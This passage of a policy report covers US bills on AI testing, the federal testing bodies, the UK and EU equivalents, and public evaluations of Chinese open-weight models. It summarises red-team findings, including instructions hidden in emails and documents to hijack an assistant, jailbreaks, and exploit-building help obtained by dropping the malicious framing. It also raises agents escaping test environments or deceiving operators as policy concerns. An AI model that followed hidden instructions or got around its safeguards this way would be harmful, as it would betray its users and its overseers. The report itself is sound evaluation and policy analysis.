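3. The group has a year to write its strategy, which the Commerce Department then publishes.
4. Within two years of enactment, NIST develops testbeds that follow the strategy. It uses them to try out draft standards, people from government, industry and academia review the results, and NIST revises and tries again.
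5. Within 180 days of completing the first demonstration, NIST reports its findings to Congress and recommends changes to the pilot, including any money or staff it needs.

The bill sets a deadline for developing the testbeds but not for completing a demonstration on them, so the report to Congress has no fixed date. The pilot is again a feasibility study, so NIST could conclude after several years that testbeds are a poor way to develop standards and still have complied with the law.

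The pilot would cover only systems that federal agencies use, but agencies buy many of the same models as everyone else. It would miss developers that never sell to the government and dangerous models that have not been released. The 2025 bill is best understood as a way to develop testing methods, and it would do little to find out whether a particular new model is dangerous.

### Section 102 and the House draft

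Section 102 of the Future of AI Innovation Act is more ambitious. The Senate Commerce Committee passed an earlier version of the bill in the previous Congress (*Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*), but it then lapsed. Under the 2026 text, the head of NIST and the energy secretary would have a year from enactment to set up a joint programme, in coordination with the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research. The programme would bring together NIST, the National Laboratories, an NSF scheme that gives researchers access to computing, and companies of all sizes. Its aims include developing standards and encouraging a "third-party ecosystem", meaning a supply of outside evaluators.

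The programme must develop automated and reproducible tests where feasible, so that every new model can be tested with little extra work and other laboratories can check the results. The two departments must also work out how much computing the tests need, research ways to reduce it, and design tests of high, medium and low computing intensity. The range of tests is one of the more useful provisions, because a small company or a university can run a low-intensity test on its own equipment, while some dangerous abilities show up only in long runs that need a lot of computing.

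The bill puts security first in the order of work. It lists autonomous hacking, weaknesses in AI software, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and dangers to critical infrastructure and energy supply. The programme could use classified testbeds at the National Laboratories for this work. The wording is a little confused, because it describes everything on the list as identifying "security vulnerabilities". A model that can break into a power company's network has a dangerous capability, but it may have no vulnerability of its own, such as a flaw that lets an attacker trick it into revealing records. Testers would need different experiments for dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities.

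The departments would also have to consider whether their tests suit models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. These models could help someone design a pathogen, but they may not answer questions in English, so a test written for chatbots might not work on them. The programme would have to organise a hackathon where outsiders try to find security problems in AI systems.

A separate clause would create a voluntary test programme for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Companies that sell these models or build them into software agents or robots could submit them. The tests would cover text, images, audio, video and code.

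The two departments would evaluate the programme within three years of its start and send their findings to Congress. The programme would end seven years after enactment.

Section 401 of the U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of 2 June 2026 copies most of this, often word for word. It names the energy secretary before NIST's head, but the two would still act jointly, so the order probably has little legal effect. A more important change is that the House draft would let all programme personnel, including those from the Energy Department, see confidential material that companies supply. The Senate text limits access to the company and NIST.

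The House draft also leaves out a Senate section that would let the departments use the same programme to discover new materials with AI and automated laboratories. Materials research might attract political support, but it would compete with safety tests for computers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* presents both as part of one idea and promotes testbeds that would evaluate models and make discoveries that benefit the economy.

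### One model's route through section 102

Suppose Congress enacts section 102 on 1 March 2027. The joint programme must exist by 1 March 2028. NIST's first progress report to Congress is due the same day, so there may be little progress to report. In May 2028 a company volunteers an unreleased model, Heron, which writes text and software. Heron and the tests and prices below are imaginary.

The testers begin with 2,000 short questions on computer security. Heron produces about 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) for each, or two million in all. At $10 per million tokens, the test costs $20.

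Next, the testers give Heron 200 hacking tasks on small sealed networks, with ten attempts at each and 500,000 tokens per attempt. This takes a billion tokens and costs $10,000. Finally, they have Heron try 20 attacks on a realistic copy of a large company's network, again with ten attempts at each. These attacks last for days and use 50 million tokens per attempt, so this test takes ten billion tokens and costs $100,000, which is 5,000 times as much as the first test.

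The bill doesn't require testers to use the three levels in order, but officials with a limited budget might run the expensive test only on models that pass the cheap quiz. This would be risky because the quiz mostly measures what a model has learned about hacking, and a model with a mediocre score might still do well on a real network by trying things for three days. Running the expensive test on a few models that failed the quiz would show how often the quiz misses a capable model.

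Heron then goes to a National Laboratory for classified tests on chemical weapons. Under the Senate's access rule, if the company marks the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) as confidential, only the company and NIST may have access to them, but the laboratory's staff have to run the model. The House draft avoids this problem. Under the Senate's rule, the company could presumably agree to share the weights, or NIST employees could run the tests in the laboratory's building.

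If the laboratory found that Heron gives real help with a chemical weapon, Section 102 wouldn't let officials delay the release or require them to give the company a written report. They might warn the company anyway, but engineers without clearance couldn't see the questions on which Heron gave that help, so they wouldn't know exactly what to fix. The company could hold Heron back and strengthen its safeguards, or release it immediately.

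The public might learn very little. Officials may publish aggregated results that don't identify the companies, for example that two of nine models gave significant help. The programme's own evaluation would be due by March 2031. The programme would end in March 2034, when Heron would be long out of date.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Heron's makers could avoid all of this by never volunteering. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would remove that choice for the largest models through their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). They introduced it on 29 September 2025, and no later version is known. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, linked to the text as introduced and reported that the two senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026.

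The energy secretary would have 90 days from enactment to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 58 days. The law would cover any developer that starts a training run of that size or substantially modifies a system above the threshold, even if another company trained it.

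A developer would have to hand over any materials the secretary requests, which may include the system's code, training data, weights and design details. A developer that failed to take part or to supply the materials couldn't release the system, sell it or give outsiders access. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

The programme's testers would have to match the skill of sophisticated attackers and use methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) they expect in the real world. Developers would get a formal report on the risks the tests found, which section 102 doesn't provide for. The secretary would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties where feasible. Within 360 days of enactment, Congress would receive a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, with yearly updates. The programme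 would have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for dealing with artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Like the section 102 programme, this one would end after seven years.

The bill includes penalties but doesn't require a model to pass any test. A developer may release a model if it takes part in the testing and provides what the secretary requests, even if the model fails every test. But the bill also sets no time limit on testing. A secretary who disliked the results might keep requesting material and argue that the developer hadn't finished taking part. The bill could therefore be weaker than a licensing system or become one in practice, depending on who runs it and how a court interprets the word "participate".

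The bill's definitions would also cause problems for testers. The programme is supposed to measure how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes any loss-of-control scenario, and the bill counts a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" as one. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user requested 200, so nearly every model would be rated almost certain to cause a loss-of-control incident. The department would need a much narrower working definition to produce meaningful figures.

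The threshold, by contrast, could become too narrow. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be exempt. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This protects companies from a sudden expansion of the programme but makes the programme slow to adapt to changes in the technology.

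Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", citing AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House wouldn't act on AI before the November election, and most Senate bills need 60 votes. No vote on the bill is known. Senator Marsha Blackburn has published a much broader draft that may offer the bill another route. The draft's contents list includes a title with the same headings on compulsory participation, penalties and an evaluation programme.

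### Cantwell's framework

Senator Maria Cantwell co-sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, whose tests and standards are voluntary. On 7 October 2026 she released a tougher six-point plan, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under the plan, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and third parties would test those models continuously. Independent auditors would then confirm that developers comply.

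The standards would cover loss of control and agents that escape from secure test environments, which the Future of AI Innovation Act's definition of a testbed doesn't address. Oversight would be stricter for systems that have dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. The standards would also cover open-source models. Developers would have to disclose risks to the public and report safety incidents.

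Continuous testing would detect changes that happen after a model's release, which a single test beforehand can't. Developers update their models, users connect them to new tools, and attackers find new tricks, so a result from March may no longer hold in September. But continuous testing would cost far more, and the framework doesn't make clear how often the tests would run. A monthly automated test would be fairly easy, but a team of weapons scientists could hardly repeat its work every month for every frontier model.

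The framework has no legislative text or settled penalties. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that it could become more than one bill, and that enforcement might include civil or criminal penalties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the six principles as a guide for both legislation and executive action, so an administration could adopt some of them without Congress.

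The framework may matter more now than when Cantwell released it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and Roll Call had reported that such a win could make her chair of the Commerce Committee again.

### NIST or the Energy Department

The best argument for using the National Laboratories is that they already have the weapons experts and classified facilities that some tests need. A tester can't type secret design information into a model on a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to move onto a classified network with computers powerful enough to run it. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, an earlier U.S. Senate bill, says that the laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and that the department has both classified and unclassified computing for its work on the nuclear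 stockpile.

Asad Ramzanali, an AI policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, made the same case at Cantwell's hearing. He said the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts and should use them to test models before release. Companies can hire biologists too, but can't give them access to weapons secrets.

Computing power alone is a weaker reason to involve the Energy Department. *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, a summary of the 2023 bill from Senator Luján's office, described the department as the only agency with the computing and data "necessary to build and test advanced AI systems". But building a model takes far more computing than testing one. NIST could rent enough for most unclassified tests, or test a model through its developer's own service, which is how most users access it. The department's laboratories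 also use their supercomputers for other work, including simulations of nuclear weapons.

Expertise in weapons is not useful for every kind of test. The aide who spoke to Roll Call suggested that national security experts should handle biological and nuclear weapons, while third-party testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Weapons laboratories are even less necessary for testing reliability or data bias. NIST's experience with measurement is more relevant to those tests, and the agency can publish its methods for others to check.

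Some of the support for the national laboratories is local. Four of the five sponsors of the 2025 TEST AI Act also lead the Senate National Labs Caucus, according to *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025), in which Senator Risch's office also praises the Idaho National Laboratory in his home state. The sponsors may still be right about classified tests, but their ties to the laboratories are a reason to check whether a given test needs one.

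A new programme would also add to several existing ones. CAISI has agreements with developers, and NIST has an evaluation platform. President Trump's order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). If Congress added both section 102 and the Hawley-Blumenthal programme, a developer might have to arrange secure access to the same model for four or five groups of officials. Each extra copy of the weights would be another target for thieves.

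The Future of AI Innovation Act would require the commerce secretary to ensure that the testbed programme doesn't duplicate the work of the Energy Department's research bodies, including the National Laboratories, or of "relevant industries". The Energy Department restriction is sensible if it stops two agencies from building the same test. The industry restriction could do harm, because independent tests often repeat a developer's own tests to see whether the results hold, and a company that objected could cite the clause. Congress could fix this by specifying that replicating a developer's results doesn't count as duplication.

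Joint programmes are slow to start. The 2025 TEST AI Act allows 180 days for two secretaries to sign a memorandum, twice as long as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill allows for one department to set up a whole programme. The 90-day deadline looks optimistic, though, because the department would have to hire testers, get them security clearances and write test protocols. Developers could be legally required to take part before the programme was ready to test their systems.

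Split leadership could cause lasting problems. Section 102 requires NIST's head and the energy secretary to act jointly but has no rule for resolving disagreements. NIST might want to publish a hacking test so that third-party evaluators could reproduce it, while the Energy Department might want to classify it so that hostile states couldn't learn from it. Only the White House could settle such a dispute.

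Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Clayton also chairs a White House task force on superintelligence.

On balance, NIST is the better choice to lead. Most tests don't need secret information, and outside evaluators can make more use of NIST's methods if it can publish them. The Energy Department's laboratories should run the tests that do need secret information, under an agreement that sets how quickly they must start and who may see the model. The 2025 TEST AI Act already puts NIST in charge, but it would need to add the classified testbed from the 2024 text and cover more than the systems federal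 agencies use. If Congress cares mainly about weapons, the case for the Energy Department is much stronger, because nearly all the important tests would take place on its networks.

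## What public testing bodies do now

NIST and the Energy Department already test AI systems, so both could build on existing work. CAISI's most detailed public reports cover Chinese models with open weights. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI needs no agreement with the developer to run them on rented computers, look for ways around their safeguards and publish the results.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

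CAISI first evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026 the centre tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks, six of which appear in the table (CAISI, 2026).

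| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
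| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

DeepSeek's model does about as well as Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics, but much worse on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, and on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions few outsiders have seen. DeepSeek's training data may have included the public test questions, which could explain the gap. But the model also does badly on public hacking puzzles, so it may instead be weaker at some kinds of work.

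CAISI combines the scores with item response theory, a method from exam research closely related to the one in AI 800-3. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro makes its odds of success about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

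On this scale DeepSeek's model was close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models only two months old. Most of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its list before it saw any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly.

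The eight-month lag is an average over a particular mix of tasks. CAISI weights five domains equally, though two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, each have only one of the nine benchmarks. The hacking score is also an estimate from a subset of the puzzles. The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it can't represent a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking. Someone who wanted a model for school mathematics could reasonably ignore the lag.

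CAISI had found DeepSeek's earlier models lacking on cost, but this one was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. NIST lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among the centre's aims, which is a reason to read its reports on Chinese rivals with some care. The cost result favours DeepSeek, which makes the rest of this report easier to trust.

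### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and NIST published the assessment on 17 July, when the weights had been public for a month.

To test security, CAISI had GLM-5.2 work as an office assistant with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hid instructions in this material and checked whether the model carried them out, which would mean an attacker had hijacked it. They used 31 publicly known attacks and four malicious tasks, which they could hide in any of the three types of material. For each combination of task and material, they chose the most effective attack on a practice set, as a real attacker might, and then measured it on new examples. None of the public attacks hijacked the model.

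CAISI then used software to write new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American models. This test used only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is weak evidence about attacks in general.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on whether a request sounded malicious. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw), although each task could run to 300 turns. A hacker would therefore get much further by leaving out the criminal motive.

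GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so it can conclude that the model is more willing to discuss dangerous biology, but not that its answers would help anyone make a weapon. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can remove its tendency to refuse, so CAISI treats these results as a minimum estimate of how easy misuse would be.

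The assessment is unusually open about how much the set-up affects a score. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. It ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. CAISI turned off the American models' external safeguards when measuring ability and turned them back on when measuring refusals. It can't get this kind of access by downloading a model, so its relations with American companies matter even when it is assessing a Chinese company's model.

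They also let CAISI publish scores for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that few people could use. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building that uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview got 57 per cent of the available points and GLM-5.2 got 21. Which model is best at hacking depends on the test, though. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 71 to 66 on the hacking puzzles.

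Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI published an assessment of its hacking ability on 17 September. CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). So CAISI published at least one more model report after Congress began asking in August why it had stopped, though this one was also about a Chinese model. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so a separate public assessment of the model's abilities is useful. In their own simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

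CAISI's reports are hard to compare over time. In December 2025 it measured how far Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. NIST warned that the scores weren't directly comparable with those in the first DeepSeek report, because CAISI had since added questions. The added questions probably improved the test, but readers can't use the two reports to see whether censorship in Chinese models is getting worse.

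### CAISI's staff and partners

ABC News calls CAISI "tiny", which is consistent with its $10 million budget. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Collin Burns was director for less than a week in April. Washington Post sources cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) said officials pushed Burns out because of an earlier job at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The next director, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, left in July without a public explanation. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher who had joined in 2024 as head of AI safety, left around the same time.

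It is hard to tell how much these departures have damaged the testing. CAISI published results on another Chinese model within days of Fall's resignation, and the GLM-5.3 assessment two months later. A small team can keep running existing tests for some time, but designing new ones takes more experience, so the loss might not show until the current tests are out of date.

CAISI partly makes up for its small size by working with other parts of government. NIST names the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as partners in developing methods and running evaluations. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Under the agreement, according to NIST, CAISI supports evaluations of models for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to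 AI. The results can influence purchases, which is about as close as CAISI comes to having power over a product.

CAISI also has private partners. It has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and has written about red-teaming competitions, in which participants compete to invent new attacks. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark gives CAISI a test it might not have had the staff to build. Scale also sells services to AI developers, so the government should check the questions itself before relying on them.

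The government has sometimes acted on AI risks without giving CAISI an obvious role. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. In July the White House set up Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating work on software vulnerabilities, and CAISI wasn't among the agencies it named. Сизов reports both episodes. CAISI can tell officials with such powers that one model is better at hacking than another, but there is no agreed threshold at which they must act.

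### Facilities that already exist

NIST was testing commercial software on secret data long before its new AI evaluation platform. It has evaluated face recognition since 2000. In the current evaluations, developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images they haven't seen and publishes the error rates under their names. For a 2019 report, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often in some demographic groups as in others. NIST could establish this because it ran every algorithm on the same photographs. The tests didn't measure how often a police force would arrest the wrong person, which also depends on the force's cameras, its settings and what officers do with a match.

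NIST also offers Dioptra, free software for testing how well machine learning models withstand attacks. In 2024 it awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a joint centre on testing and evaluating AI. In August 2026 NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme led by the Energy Department that uses AI to speed up scientific research (NIST, 2026). It takes part through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure, whose work is closer to industrial research than to safety testing.

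At the National Laboratories, "testbed" often refers to hardware. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has an AI Testbed where researchers can apply for time on new kinds of AI chips. They can find out whether a chip trains a model faster or uses less electricity, but they don't use the testbed to check whether a model would help a terrorist. Oak Ridge's centre for research on AI security, which has existed since 2023, is more relevant to the bills.

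The most relevant work takes place in secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. In 2025 the agency and the company described a filter they had built together to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. It classified about 96 per cent of test conversations correctly. Outsiders can't check the expert judgements behind the filter, but the government's knowledge led to a change in a commercial product.

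If Congress enacted the Future of AI Innovation Act, officials could bring much of this existing work under section 102. The voluntary test programme for foundation models would also resemble the testing CAISI already does under its agreements with developers. Those agreements cover joint research as well as testing, according to CDO Magazine. The Act would add a legal duty, deadlines and work on cheaper tests. A report to Congress that only counted testbeds could look impressive by including Argonne's chips, so legislators would do better to ask how many models the programme had tested, and for what.

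### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute in 2023 within its science and technology department. No act of Parliament establishes it or gives it power over companies. Developers let it test unreleased models by agreement, as they do with CAISI, and the two bodies have tested some of these models together. CAISI also runs many of its tests on Inspect, free evaluation software from the British institute.

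UK AISI and CAISI worked together again in July 2026, on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot made the model available on its servers on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. That was too late for a usual pre-release test, but it gave defenders about four days' notice before the weights were due.

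The testers used ExploitBench and a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 started with access to one part of the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It reached step 17 on average over ten attempts. The older GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models had reached 28.5.

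Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models had managed it six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the test shows that the model can complete the attack but not how reliably. The average step reached is more informative because it also takes the nine failed attempts into account.

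The simulation was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had ensured that a route to the end existed. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. Many real businesses fit that description.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. The same publication gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent, although CAISI's own assessment of that model earlier that month gave 21.4 per cent, with an error of 0.9 points. The increase is unexplained. It doesn't affect the ranking, but the two scores would fall on opposite sides of a 23 per cent threshold.

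The evaluation isn't known to have changed Kimi K3. The model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks, and the testers had no power to make Moonshot improve them. Earlier tests of American models had more direct results because the developers were cooperating. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the British institute had spent months trying to get past the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, starting before either product was released. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software and retrained some of its filters in response. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

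These accounts come from OpenAI, and a company has little reason to publicize warnings it ignored. But they are good examples of what a tester without legal powers can do. When an institute finds a way past a safeguard, it has proved that the safeguard is flawed, and the developer can usually see how to fix it. If it finds nothing, the safeguard may be strong, or the testers may have needed more time.

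Testing many models over several years also lets an institute measure trends. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. It matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, using partly different tests, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Governments can use the gap to estimate how soon a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will reach one that anyone can download.

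### The European Union

The European Union has put much of its testing money into ordinary products. The European Commission and national governments jointly fund its Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which opened in 2023 as four networks of sites. AgrifoodTEF covers farming and food, TEF-Health medicine, AI-MATTERS manufacturing, and CitCom.ai cities. The sites include farmland, hospitals, factory equipment and city streets.

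Any company with an AI or robotics product for one of these sectors can apply, but the facilities are mainly for small and medium-sized firms. Universities and public bodies can also use some of the services. The product should already work in a laboratory, because the facilities test whether it also works in realistic conditions.

Suppose a company with six employees has built a camera that identifies weeds for a crop sprayer. The company finds a site in AgrifoodTEF's online catalogue that grows the right crop, and agrees with the staff on a test plan, a price and who will own the data. Small firms can often get a discount, which counts as state aid. If the site grants the discount under the EU's rule for small amounts of aid, the company has to declare any similar aid it has already received, because the limit is €300,000 from any one country over three years.

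The site then runs the camera over 10,000 plants, of which 2,000 are weeds. The camera identifies 1,900 of the weeds (95 per cent) and mistakes 240 of the 8,000 crop plants for weeds, so it would have sprayed 3 per cent of the crop. The company can show these figures to farmers or use them to improve the product. The figures apply only to that crop, soil and season, and a wet spring might produce worse results. The facility's report isn't a safety certificate, and the company remains responsible for meeting any legal requirements.

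A small company that is unsure about those requirements can apply to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in the EU's AI Act that lets a company develop and test a product under an authority's supervision. (Testers also use "sandbox" for a sealed computer environment, which is unrelated.) The act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or with other countries, and small companies generally take part free of charge. The authority can direct them to a testing facility, and at the end it writes a report that they can use as evidence of compliance.

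Article 84 of the AI Act separately requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These would test products for the Commission and for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale comply with the law. Companies couldn't order tests from them. The structures would also develop new test methods and give independent technical advice. The idea comes from a 2019 regulation on product safety, under which national authorities can use shared EU laboratories for tests they lack the equipment to do.

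For example, a small country's authority might suspect that a program for sorting job applications rejects older people unfairly. It may have lawyers but nobody who can test the program, so it asks a support structure to run 5,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. If the older applicant does worse in 600 pairs and better in 100, the structure can report a clear difference in treatment. The authority, not the structure, decides whether the difference is illegal, and may then order the company to correct the program or take it off the market.

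## Information that developers share voluntarily

CAISI needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release. In the American bills, information is voluntary if no law requires the developer to share it. A developer may therefore refuse, supply a model without the documents that explain its training, or stop sharing after a year. Sharing counts as voluntary whether the developer wants free advice from weapons experts or fears what officials will do if it refuses.

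### The clauses in the Future of AI Innovation Act

The U.S. Senate bill of 26 February 2026 would have CAISI assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". Its testbed section states that it does not require anyone to disclose information, including trade secrets, confidential business information and privileged material. The House draft of June also keeps CAISI's standards voluntary but would make large developers report critical safety incidents to the centre, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*.

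Suppose the developers of Heron, the imaginary model used earlier, give CAISI its weights and a file on failed safeguards, and mark both as confidential. A journalist then requests the file under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records. FOIA already protects confidential business information, but the agency has to decide whether the material qualifies, and the journalist can challenge that decision in court. The bill would instead use FOIA's exemption for material protected by another statute, and let the contributor decide what is confidential. Because the bill sets no test for confidentiality, Heron's developers could apply the label to information that was merely embarrassing.

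Only Heron's makers and CAISI could see the marked material. This would keep it from rivals, but also from the intelligence agencies and the White House office to which, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI's staff have been reporting informally. The subsection has no exception for Congress or for emergencies, such as learning from a file that Heron had broken into another company's network. Heron's makers could presumably agree to wider sharing, but someone would have to ask them first.

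The bill is less clear about CAISI's own findings. The limit on access applies to content that a company "voluntarily provided", which doesn't describe a score CAISI produced. The FOIA clause omits those words and covers any content the contributor deems confidential, so a company could argue that it may deem a bad score confidential. Another clause lets NIST's director publish "aggregated, deidentified information". The sponsors probably didn't expect CAISI to publish named results for models that companies volunteer.

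Combining companies' results does little to hide each company's figure when few take part. If two developers contribute models and CAISI reports that attackers got past the safeguards in 12 per cent of attempts on average, a developer that knows its own figure was 4 per cent can work out that its rival's was 20 per cent.

The bill's bar on new enforcement powers applies only to NIST's director. The commerce secretary, who oversees NIST, would keep the department's existing power to control exports.

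The bill would also bar companies under the control or influence of the Chinese, Russian, North Korean or Iranian governments from using CAISI's resources. If having a model tested counts as using those resources, such a company couldn't volunteer a closed model for testing. CAISI could still test anything the company released publicly.

### Agreements with CAISI since 2024

The US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They didn't provide for public reporting of the tests or cover other frontier developers.

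Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement with the institute by March 2025. Musk was then leading a campaign of government cuts that threatened the institute. The institute needed xAI's consent to test the company's models, and Musk had some influence over whether the institute survived. It survived partly because Congress and the technology industry supported it.

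CAISI's current agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. An administration can therefore change what CAISI tests for by agreeing on new terms with these five companies, without a vote in Congress or a public consultation.

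CAISI has roughly 30 staff for this work, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither developers nor the rest of the government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

### The executive order of June 2026

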